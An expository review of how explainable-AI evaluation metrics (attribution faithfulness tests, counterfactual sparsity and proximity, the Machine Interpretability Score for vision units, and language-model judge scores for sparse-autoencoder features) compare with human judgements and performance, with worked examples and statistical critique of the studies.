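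Measuring how well people perform with explanations does not necessarily show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking heat maps, reject the others and make better decisions, even though none of the heat maps reflects how the model reached its answer.

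Colin and colleagues' procedure would catch this trick, because participants have to predict the model's output without a heat map and would learn nothing useful from random words. But it would not catch every false explanation. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by snow, and every snowy photograph also contains pine trees. People shown heat maps that wrongly highlight the trees would learn to predict the classifier perfectly, until they saw a photograph of a wolf in a snowy field without trees. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves allow some role for prediction tests, citing forward simulation as a way to check whether an explanation leads people to the model's decision.

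Their objection to using ratings or improved decisions as evidence of faithfulness is persuasive. Claims about understanding or usefulness still need to be tested with people, and researchers can test faithfulness separately on models whose workings they already know.

In one such test, Li and colleagues painted patches on some images, reversed the labels of those images and trained classifiers on the result, so that only the patch could lead a classifier to the right label. A faithful attribution should highlight the patch. *XAI-Units* (2025) goes further and builds small networks by hand, together with artificial data, so that the correct attribution for each input is known exactly. *OpenXAI* (2022) uses logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read and compare with the attributions.

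These tests can expose particular faults. If a model's output has levelled off near its maximum, a small change to a decisive variable hardly affects it, so an attribution based on plain sensitivity will miss the variable. Integrated Gradients can recover the variable's full contribution. When a model's workings are known, researchers can also validate the faithfulness scores themselves. In the M4 benchmark, success at finding the patch correlated at 0.37 with the area between the curves, 0.31 with the average drop and −0.17 with infidelity after reversal. None of these correlations is strong, but the comparison is imperfect. On ResNet-50, all three methods found the patch almost perfectly, which leaves little variation to predict, and the patch test used specially trained classifiers.

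A test on a model whose workings are known is most informative when that model resembles the one that needs explaining. A method that finds a painted square may still fail on a network that combines thousands of subtle cues, so *XAI-Units* does not claim to rank methods definitively. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and ask researchers to measure *how* faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

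### Matching the evidence to the claim

A good deletion score supports only the claim that removing the highlighted parts, in the way the researcher removed them, changes this model's output. To claim that a method finds the real causes of predictions, a researcher also needs to show that it succeeds on similar models whose workings are known. To claim that the explanations help people predict a model's output, the researcher needs a test like that of Colin and colleagues. High ratings are evidence only that people find an explanation convincing, and a close match with a human-written reference is evidence only that people would have given a similar one.

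In its benchmark experiments, *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* counts an explanation as good only if it passes separate checks for faithfulness, stability and plausibility, so high plausibility can't make up for low faithfulness. The paper also trains its filter on quality labels that can include human ratings.

The Medellín team had an unusually good opportunity to test faithfulness because a logistic regression's workings are known. Its comparison of SHAP attributions with the model's weights is evidence that the attributions describe the model correctly.

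## Distance and sparsity measures for counterfactual explanations

An attribution shows how much each input contributed to a prediction, but a person whose bank has refused a loan may want to know what would have changed the answer. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different prediction, for example "with an income of $60,000, you would have got the loan". Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, describe the standard way to find one. A program searches for the input that minimises

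penalty for missing the desired prediction + *C* × distance from the original input

where *C* sets how strongly the search avoids large changes. Distance is therefore part of the recipe, and researchers also use it to judge the result.

The example below uses loan applications with five variables, as in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), but its figures are invented. Sparsity is the number of variables that change. Proximity is the total change, with each variable's change divided by its range so that dollars and credit points are comparable.

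| Variable | Range | Applicant | Counterfactual A | Counterfactual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Credit score | 550 | 620 | 620 | 675 |
| Loan amount | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $17,500 |
| Employment | – | Private sector | Private sector | Private sector |
| Education | – | High school | High school | High school |
| **Sparsity** | | | 1 | 2 |
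| **Proximity** | | | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |

Lower is better on both measures, so A scores better on sparsity and B on proximity. The proximity result depends on the data set. If incomes in the bank's records had a range of $200,000, A's proximity would be 0.10 and A would score better on both measures, although the applicant would still need the same $20,000 raise.

Developers still rely on these measures. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, scores distance and sparsity, as well as whether the prediction changes and how well the counterfactual fits the data. *RecourseBench* (2026) favors sparse counterfactuals because changing fewer variables is "cognitively and operationally simpler", and *FCx* (2026) aims for few changes to make the explanation more interpretable. Sparsity has little psychological support. *NICE* (2021) cites the working-memory limit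 of five to nine items that advocates of small rule sets also cite. Both loan counterfactuals are far below that limit, so it gives no reason to prefer one change to two.

### Seven metrics and 85 counterfactuals

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared sparsity, proximity and five other metrics with people's ratings.

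| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Closeness | Average distance from the counterfactual to the five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed variables are to each other |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new class according to one model, multiplied by its probability according to a second model |
| Trust score | How much nearer the counterfactual is to training examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class |
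| Completeness | Share of the importance of the five most important variables, according to SHAP, that belongs to the changed ones |

Despite its name, the trust score involves no measurement of anyone's trust.

The team trained classifiers on three public data sets, covering edible and poisonous mushrooms, seven levels of obesity, and heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with a single method, which searches for inputs close to typical members of the new class. They chose 30 counterfactuals each for mushrooms and obesity. For heart disease they used all 25 that the method could produce from 60 test patients.

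Each of 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals, giving 2,004 sets of ratings, or about 24 per counterfactual. Participants saw a table of the original and changed inputs with the differences highlighted. They judged whether the model's predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. The five ratings were correlated, so the team averaged them into one quality score. That score depends partly on whether participants thought the prediction was accurate, even though a good explanation can accompany a wrong prediction.

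Over all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with combined quality (*r* = 0.307). The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The correlations within each data set differed from these overall results.

| Data set | Metrics that correlated with several ratings | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
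| Obesity levels | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | None | Not significant |

Diversity's correlations have opposite signs in two rows, so pooling the data sets partly cancels them. Pooling also mixes distances that are hard to compare, since the mushroom data have 22 variables and the heart-patient data have 13. The results for each data set are therefore more informative than the near-zero overall figures, and they count against using one metric for every data set.

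### Which way the scale ran

Liedeker and colleagues take the mushroom result to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes, and the obesity result to mean that they preferred fuller explanations. Both interpretations hold only if a high score means approval. But on the questionnaire, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scores.

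The average ratings do not appear to be reversed. Understandability has the lowest average of the five questions, 1.87, while sufficiency of detail has 2.12. This makes understandability the explanations' best-rated quality on the original scale, but on a reversed scale it would be the worst-rated, and the typical participant would have found the explanations hard to understand. An earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024), used the same questions and scale with 280 people and a credit-risk model. About 75% of participants considered counterfactuals understandable but only about 40% considered them detailed enough, which fits the original scale much better than a reversed one.

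The team may still have reversed the scores before calculating the correlations. If they did not, every interpretation flips, and people preferred more and larger changes to the mushrooms and less varied, less complete explanations of obesity levels. The mushroom result arguably makes more sense this way, because one of the ratings was sufficiency of detail, and it would be odd if people found an explanation more detailed when it mentioned fewer changes. But a higher trust score would then go with worse ratings, which is harder to explain.

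Because of the uncertainty, a developer cannot use the study to decide whether to make counterfactuals shorter. The uncertainty doesn't affect the size of the correlations or the finding that they vary between data sets.

### What the weak correlations can rule out

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 within a data set. With 30 counterfactuals, an observed correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 25 it has to exceed about 0.40. A metric with a true correlation of 0.3 would therefore usually have been missed. In the heart disease data, an observed correlation of 0.1 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.5. False positives are also a risk, because seven metrics, six outcomes and three data sets make 126 correlations, and about six of them would reach significance if no metric were related to the ratings.

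Liedeker and colleagues argue that a good proxy would have produced a large correlation, and that one below 0.3 would have little practical use. But noise in the ratings lowers every correlation, so even a good proxy might not have produced a large one. The team reports low agreement between individuals and "modest" reliability for the averages, but gives no values from which to calculate a noise ceiling. The counterfactuals also received very similar ratings. On mushrooms, the combined score had a standard deviation of only 0.17 on the four-point scale. If individual scores for the same counterfactual had a standard deviation of 0.6, averaging 24 of them would leave noise of about 0.12, which would make up about half the variance and put the ceiling near 0.7.

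The second part overlooks the most common use of these metrics, comparing methods. A correlation that is weak across single explanations can be strong across method averages, but an experiment with one generation method cannot test this. Using one method probably also narrowed the range of quality, since this method already favours counterfactuals that are close to the original and typical of their new class. Adding crude counterfactuals from a simpler method would test whether the metrics can at least identify the bad ones.

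### Combining the metrics

Researchers often report several metrics, assuming that together they cover what a single metric misses. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 (2⁷ − 1) combinations of seven metrics. For each combination, they trained five kinds of statistical model to predict each rating on each data set, then tested the predictions on counterfactuals not used in training.

They measured success with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Linear regression averaged −1.25. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but still averaged −0.47. In the paper's example, satisfaction ratings on heart disease, random forests beat the average guess with 95 of the 127 metric combinations, but usually by little. The mean *R*² was 0.07 and the best was 0.33, from a combination of three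 metrics. The best result declined beyond three or four metrics.

The team concludes that the metrics don't complement each other. The decline is weak evidence for this, because the heart-disease data contain only 25 counterfactuals. In each round, the model learned from 20 and predicted the other five. With seven metrics and 20 examples, a flexible model will pick up accidental patterns even if every metric carries useful information. The 0.33 is unreliable in the other direction, because it is the best of 127 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The analysis does show that nobody could build a dependable formula for the ratings from these 85 counterfactuals. Finding out whether such a formula exists would take far more of them. The team calculates that detecting a true *R*² of 0.15 would require about 89 per data set.

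### What people choose

Measures can be checked against people's choices between two explanations as well as their ratings of single ones. Choudhury and colleagues showed 20 crowdworkers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two counterfactuals, and asked which counterfactual they would find more acceptable. People chose the one with better proximity about 64% of the time and the sparser one about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

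The paper presents these figures as a failure of the metrics, but the pairs were unusually difficult. The team had also created a weighted version of proximity, which treats some variables as harder to change, and used only pairs on which the weighted and unweighted versions disagreed. This excluded pairs on which people might have agreed with both versions. Even so, unweighted proximity predicted people's choices better than the weighted version, which was right only 36% of the time.

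Participants' comments suggest why common weights did badly. One person would rather move from a private to a government job than borrow less, while others found the loan amount the easiest thing to change. In the loan example, someone who counts a change in the loan amount as three times as hard would give B a weighted distance of 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25 and so prefer A, at 0.20. People also rejected options that required too large a change in any one variable. In a second study with 41 participants, a model that combined each person's weights with their limits on how much each variable could change predicted choices with 84% accuracy. But the model has to learn from each user's earlier choices, so it cannot replace asking people.

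People also don't consistently want the fewest changes. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), a critical review, describes a study in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one. In the 2024 credit-risk experiment, Liedeker and colleagues varied the number of variables in three types of explanation. About 35% of participants found explanations with one variable detailed enough, compared with 50% for two and 60% for three. For counterfactuals, however, understandability hardly depended on the number of variables.

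Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The ratings help to explain what counting changed variables leaves out. In one counterfactual, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would earn an above-average salary if she got a bachelor's degree. Only one variable changes, so the sparsity is excellent, but getting the degree would take years.

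Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used the same data in a second paper, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, to predict satisfaction from the other seven ratings. Their model reached an *R*² of about 0.72 on counterfactuals it had not seen. The strongest predictors were feasibility and trust, meaning the belief that the changes would bring about the desired outcome. The *R*² is far higher than anything the computed metrics achieved, but the predictors are human ratings. The same person gave all eight ratings of an explanation, so a general liking for it would raise them together.

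Domnich and colleagues also conclude that complexity is largely independent of satisfaction. Their complexity scale ran from −2 ("too simple") to 2 ("too complex"), with the ideal at 0, and satisfaction was highest near 0. If people dislike both extremes, a linear analysis will find little relation even when complexity matters a great deal.

### What helps people learn

Kuhl and colleagues measured performance instead of preference. Participants fed imaginary aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a good diet made the pack grow. After every second round, they saw a counterfactual showing what they should have chosen. One group saw the counterfactual closest to their own choice, while the other saw what the team called a plausible one. Plausible counterfactuals had to be examples from the training data, so they were often further from the participant's choice.

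Among the 74 of 100 participants who remained after exclusions, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the last two of the 12 rounds than those who saw plausible ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. This is some of the best evidence for proximity as a proxy, because the experiment varied the explanations and measured how well people then did. It also counts against using closeness to the training data as a proxy, since the plausible counterfactuals would score almost perfectly on that measure.

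The advantage of the closest counterfactuals may not carry over to loans or medicine. Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so they could not benefit from a counterfactual that resembled a realistic case. Those shown the closest counterfactuals were also no better at naming the plants that mattered, so they may have made better feeding choices without understanding the rule any better.

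The two groups rated the explanations as similarly helpful and usable, so a survey alone would have missed the difference in performance. Automatic judges trained on ratings have the same limit. Domnich and colleagues trained language models on their survey data, and the models sorted explanations into low, medium and high ratings with up to 85% accuracy. Such a judge could screen out counterfactuals that people would dislike, but training on ratings would not have led it to favor the ones that helped Kuhl's participants feed the aliens.

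## Image-similarity scores for units in vision networks

Some researchers try to explain the individual units of a vision network, rather than single predictions as counterfactuals do. A unit is a single neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same filter to different places in an image. For each image, a unit produces a number called its activation. If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show striped fur, a researcher may conclude that it detects stripes, and the photographs serve as its explanation. But many units respond strongly to things with nothing obvious in common, such as cats and cars, and then the photographs explain little.

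### The two-image task

In 2021, Borowski and colleagues proposed a test of how much people learn about a unit from example photographs. A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate the unit and nine from the opposite end of its activation range. The participant also sees two new query images, one from each end, and picks the one they think activates the unit more. Random guessing is right half the time. The unit's human score is the share of correct answers. As with word intrusion for topics, the researcher knows the right answer, so nobody has to rate how clear an explanation feels.

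In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave this task to more than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study covered 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people per unit. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, to much larger recent ones. The team collected over 130,000 answers and kept the 76,000 that passed its quality checks.

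With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. The team also tried synthetic reference images, which a program generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and people did worse with these on every network tested.

### Replacing the participant with a similarity function

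A person can solve the task by judging which query image looks more like the strongly activating set, and a program can do the same with a measure of how similar two images look. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried this with LPIPS, which compares how an older vision network responds to the two images. Their program picked the query image most similar to any of the nine strongly activating ones. Its agreement with people's choices reached at most 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it did best for the early layers of the one network they examined.

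In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) switched to DreamSim, a newer measure, and used both sets of reference images. To define their Machine Interpretability Score, let *E*⁺ be the strongly activating reference images, *E*⁻ the weakly activating ones, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the two query images.

1. For each query image *q* and each set *E*, average the similarity between *q* and the nine images in *E*. Call the result *s*(*q*, *E*).
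2. For each query image, subtract one average from the other: Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻). A positive value means that the image looks more like the strongly activating set.
3. Subtract the two results: *d* = Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻).
4. Turn *d* into a probability of choosing correctly with the sigmoid function: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α*d*)), where α sets how quickly confidence grows with *d*.
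5. Repeat this for 20 tasks with different images, and average the values of *p*.

Here is one task with invented similarities for a unit that responds to striped fur.

| Query image | Similarity to strong set | Similarity to weak set | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (strongly activating) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Desk lamp (weakly activating) | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The difference *d* is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. With an invented α of 5, *p* is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. If both query images had the same Δ, *d* would be 0 and *p* would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

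The only parameter that the team fitted was α. They chose it so that the scores of 5% of the units, or about 38, had roughly the same range as the human scores. Since α mainly stretches or compresses the scale, it has little effect on which units score higher than others. (The paper gives its value as 0.16. DreamSim similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could not produce a score above about 0.66, yet the paper reports averages of 0.99. The team may have divided by 0.16 instead.)

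The score needs no new participants, but it relies on earlier ones because DreamSim's developers trained the model to match people's judgements of how similar images are. That probably helps explain why the score works. Anyone who wants to use it on X-rays, for example, should therefore first check that DreamSim's similarity scores agree with a radiologist's judgements.

### Predicting human scores for new units

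Zimmermann and colleagues compared their score with the human data from 2023, and repeated the comparison with LPIPS and another older similarity measure, DISTS.

| Similarity measure | Correlation across models | Correlation across units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | About 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The correlation across models is nearly perfect whichever measure the score uses, so it is weak evidence of whether the score can find the unclear units within a network. The correlation is high partly because it averages over many units. The 2023 experiment also tested two of the nine networks in several settings, which gave 14 conditions. Some of those settings used harder tasks, which would widen the range of scores and raise the correlation if the comparison includes them.

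The 0.80 across units is more informative, and it is close to the noise ceiling of 0.82, which the team estimated by simulating 30 people per unit answering correctly at random, at that unit's observed success rate. The ceiling is approximate because a success rate observed in 30 answers is partly luck. If it is about right, though, the 2023 data could hardly show that a better score was an improvement. The team notes that testing an improved version might require more human answers.

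They then used the score to predict results for units that nobody had tested with people. They computed it for all such units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.59 in one and 0.63 in the other. They gave 236 new participants the two-image task for these units. People did better on the high-scoring units than on the randomly chosen units from 2023, and worse on the low-scoring ones. Both gaps were statistically significant, and the human scores were close to the predicted values.

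This evidence is stronger than that for most of the proxies in earlier sections, because the team fixed its predictions before collecting the answers. The correlation on the new units was 0.85, but the sample contained only extreme units, so this figure doesn't show that the score can tell apart two units in the middle of the range.

Zimmermann and colleagues call the experiment a causal intervention, but they selected existing units and did not change any. The experiment shows that the score can find units that people understand, which is what a researcher needs when deciding where to look in a network. They did not test whether altering the network to raise a unit's score would make that unit easier for people to understand.

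### Scoring 70 million units

The 2023 experiment cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit. With the automatic score, Zimmermann and colleagues could evaluate more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Scoring a network took less than an hour on average on a single graphics processor.

The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Most of the difference came from each network's least interpretable units, since the best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores (correlation between −0.5 and −0.6). Similarly, when the team trained a single ResNet-50, its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then fell as accuracy rose. The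 team suggests that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

Tests with people have confirmed the score more directly than its negative relation with accuracy. In the 2023 data, human scores with photographs did not depend on a network's accuracy, although nine networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation. The other networks include designs unlike any of those nine. Topic coherence scores agreed less with people when researchers applied them to new kinds of model, and the same could happen with image-similarity scores.

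*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a recent human experiment, tested six networks with different tasks and found no significant correlation between accuracy and how well people understood the networks' features. The paper concludes that the two are unrelated. But for accuracy on the same kind of image classification, the estimated correlations were −0.48 to −0.60, about the same as the correlation over 835 networks. With only six networks, these results are compatible with both that negative relation and no relation.

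### Recognising extremes

Success at the two-image task shows only a narrow understanding of a unit. For 20 tasks, the score uses the 200 images that activate the unit most strongly and the 200 that activate it most weakly, from a collection of about 1.28 million. These 400 images are about 0.03% of the collection, and the score doesn't measure how the unit responds to the rest.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people also understand how units respond to less extreme images. They kept the reference images the same but chose query images that activated the unit less strongly. Even at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, people's accuracy fell sharply with photographs as reference images, and almost to chance with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people understood well in the original task were not necessarily easy in this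 one.

The harder task could be unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at its extreme and to something else at the 99th percentile. The team looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth one, which makes a sudden change in what the unit detects less likely but does not rule it out. If many units do change in this way, photographs from the extreme poorly explain what those units usually do.

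The score also depends on the type of explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues computed it for synthetic reference images too, and it again matched the human ranking of networks well (a correlation of 0.95). Both people and the score did worse than with photographs, though. In the 2023 data, people's understanding of a unit from photographs was only partly related to their understanding of it from synthetic images, and for some networks hardly at all. Anyone who claims that a unit is interpretable therefore has to say which type of explanation people would see.

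### Solving the task by elimination

A participant can also find the right answer without knowing what activates the unit. If all the weakly activating reference images show corn and one query image shows corn, the other query image must be the right choice. Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing only the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry little or no information about what it detects. If people relied only on the strongly activating images, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

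| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original 2023 task | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |

People beat chance on both networks, and by a larger margin on ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues compare each network with its own baseline and conclude that this reverses the ranking, making ViT-B/32 more interpretable than ResNet-50.

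The high baselines are a serious problem for the task, but the reversal depends on how one corrects for them. Suppose people recognise the answer from the strongly activating images in a share *k* of the trials, and otherwise match the baseline accuracy *b*. Their accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, so *k* = (accuracy − *b*) / (1 − *b*), which is about 57% for both networks. With this correction, neither network is more interpretable, which fits the 2023 finding that most networks barely differed.

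The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness, because similarity between the weakly activating query image and its own set raises *d* directly. This would happen with a second invented unit whose strongly activating images have little in common, but whose weakly activating images all show a plain blue sky.

| Query image | Similarity to strong set | Similarity to weak set | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
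| Bicycle (strongly activating) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Blue sky (weakly activating) | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

Now *d* is 0.50 and *p*, again with an α of 5, is 0.92. The unit scores higher than the stripe detector, although nobody could tell from its photographs what it responds to. People would also do well on this task, so a high correlation between the score and human accuracy does not rule out this problem. The earlier program of Klindt and colleagues avoids it by ignoring the weakly activating images, but matched people's choices only moderately.

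Colin and colleagues use two other tasks, in which participants can't find the answer by ruling out a wrong image. Participants study a feature's explanation, then either click where they expect the feature to respond in a new photograph or describe the feature in their own words. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The team analysed 13,400 answers from 377 people. Networks that did well on one task usually did well on the other.

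People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. Participants were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose network, but clicked less accurately on its features than on those of any other network. They also agreed least with one another when describing its features.

These tasks also have weaknesses. The clicking score compares the clicks with an attribution method's estimate of where the feature responds, so it depends partly on how faithful that method is. When the team rescored the clicks with a second attribution method, the broad order of the networks stayed the same. A program grades the written descriptions by comparing them with the feature's images, so that result is another automatic score.

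### Training networks to raise the score

In both papers, Zimmermann and colleagues envision training networks to be interpretable by including an automatic score in the training objective. They leave this for future work because it would first require a version of the score that a training algorithm can use. They warn that this training might produce networks that score extremely well but remain hard for people to understand.

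They did use the score to compare sparse autoencoders, which is a mild form of selection. For one layer of ResNet-50, the original units averaged 0.854, and the best of eight autoencoder settings reached 0.922. They saw no strong benefit for a layer of GoogLeNet that already scored 0.912. The human experiments covered only the networks' own units, so it is unknown whether people would notice the improvement in ResNet-50.

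The closest human evidence on training concerns a different property, which is how localized a network's features are. Colin and colleagues found that people understood features better in networks whose features respond to small, well-defined regions of an image. The training of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is designed to encourage such features. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, DINOv3 scored 79.6 and DINOv2 scored 71. This is encouraging, but the two networks differ in other ways too. CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, scored 79.7, and an older network of the same size, trained only to classify images, scored 86.

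Anyone who trains a network on the Machine Interpretability Score will need more than the two-image task to check the result. Training could raise the score by making units respond to the overall colour of an image. The ResNet-50 scored above chance even before any training, when its units appeared to depend heavily on colour. If a unit's strongest images are all blue and its weakest all orange, the score will be close to its maximum and human participants will get nearly every task right, even if the network's decisions depend on something much more complicated. To detect this, the developer would have to test people on less extreme images, or ask them where in a photograph the unit responds.

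## Language-model scores for explanations of internal features

For language models, researchers usually explain an internal feature with a sentence instead of photographs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers at each one. As in vision networks, a sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a combination of a few features. Each feature has an activation at every token and fires at the few tokens where that activation is above zero. Some autoencoders have a million features, far too many for people to describe by hand, so a language model called the explainer usually writes the descriptions. It reads snippets of text on which a feature fires and describes the feature briefly. A second model, the judge, reads the description and predicts where the feature will fire in new snippets. The description scores higher when these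 predictions are better.

In *C²R*, a paper on training sparse autoencoders, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that fired on "round", "circular" and "cylindrical". The explainer's description was that it fires on "words describing round or circular shapes". The judge then had to pick out, from a list of 15 snippets, those on which the feature fires. Most had nothing to do with shapes, but one mentioned "two big round holes" and another was about the eleventh round of a sporting competition. A judge that follows the description will not pick the snippet about the competition. If the feature in fact responds to the word "round" whatever it means, that choice will be wrong, and the description will rightly lose a point.

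### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

score = Σ(*a* − ā)(*p* − p̄) / √[Σ(*a* − ā)² × Σ(*p* − p̄)²]

Here is the calculation for a few words of one snippet, with invented numbers.

| | drew | two | big | round | holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
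| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

The averages are 2 and 3, the top of the fraction is 54, and the two sums below it are 48 and 72, so the score is 54/√(48 × 72), or about 0.92. The judge's prediction for "holes" was too high, which lowers the score a little. In practice, researchers pool the tokens of all the snippets before calculating the correlation. They usually mix snippets on which the feature fires most strongly with random ones.

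Simulation takes a lot of computing and a capable judge, so researchers also use two yes-or-no tests. In detection, the judge reads a whole snippet and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. The right answer is yes for the snippet about the holes with "round" marked, and no for a snippet about "the right mindset to succeed" with "mindset" marked. Fuzzing can expose a mistake that detection would miss. If the explainer had written that the feature fires on words for openings, the judge would still correctly say that it fires in the snippet about the holes, but would reject the mark on "round".

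A common score for these tests is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing snippets accepted + share of other snippets rejected)

Suppose the feature fires in 20 of 25 snippets and a judge predicts that it fires in all of them. The judge is right on 80% of the snippets, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. Jin and colleagues and the benchmark SAEBench report the plain share of correct predictions instead of balanced accuracy.

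Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the describe-and-simulate method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 described single neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, then simulated the neurons from those descriptions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite this work as showing that the simulation score agrees with human judgement. That evidence is about simulation scores for neurons, but researchers now mostly use other judges and yes-or-no tests on sparse-autoencoder features.

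### An intruder test without a description

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the explainer described it badly, or that the judge misread a good description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) evaluate features without using descriptions. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can predict from examples where it will fire, even if no one can put its meaning into words.

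Chang and colleagues devised an intruder test for topics, which has since been adapted to internal features. A participant, human or model, sees five snippets of 32 tokens each. The feature fires in four of them, and the participant has to identify the fifth, the intruder. Highlights mark the tokens where the feature fires in the four snippets, and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder. All four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test also covers weak activations. A feature's score is the share of intruders identified, which would be 20% by guessing.

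Human accuracy averaged 65% on 56 features from four autoencoders trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations. It was lower for weaker ones, as with units in vision networks, but still well above chance.

On the same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the 56 features had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The model found fewer intruders than people did on most features. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the model does not succeed by finding patterns too convoluted for people to see.

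The human participants were the authors. They chose among shuffled snippets without knowing which tenth of the range each came from, so they had little opportunity to favour the method. But specialists in sparse autoencoders know what kinds of patterns to expect. The participants also saw the same feature several times and could learn from earlier examples, while the model started afresh each time. The study therefore shows that Claude agrees with two specialists, but other readers might find fewer intruders.

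The correlation of 0.85 is probably close to the highest these data allow. People saw only 10 to 20 sets of snippets per feature, so their scores are noisy. With 15 sets, a feature whose true accuracy is 65% will usually score between about 40% and 90%. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across features, which would fit the reported spread, noise would make up about 14% of their variance and limit the expected correlation to about 0.93.

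The two people's scores correlated at 0.87 across 40 features, with only three to five sets per feature. By the same reasoning, the scores of two people who answered separate groups of four sets would correlate at only about 0.6. The two people probably answered the same sets, so an unusually easy set would have raised both their scores. On these features, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

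Paulo and Belrose also compared the human scores with other automatic scores for the same 56 features.

| Automatic score | Pearson correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.48 |

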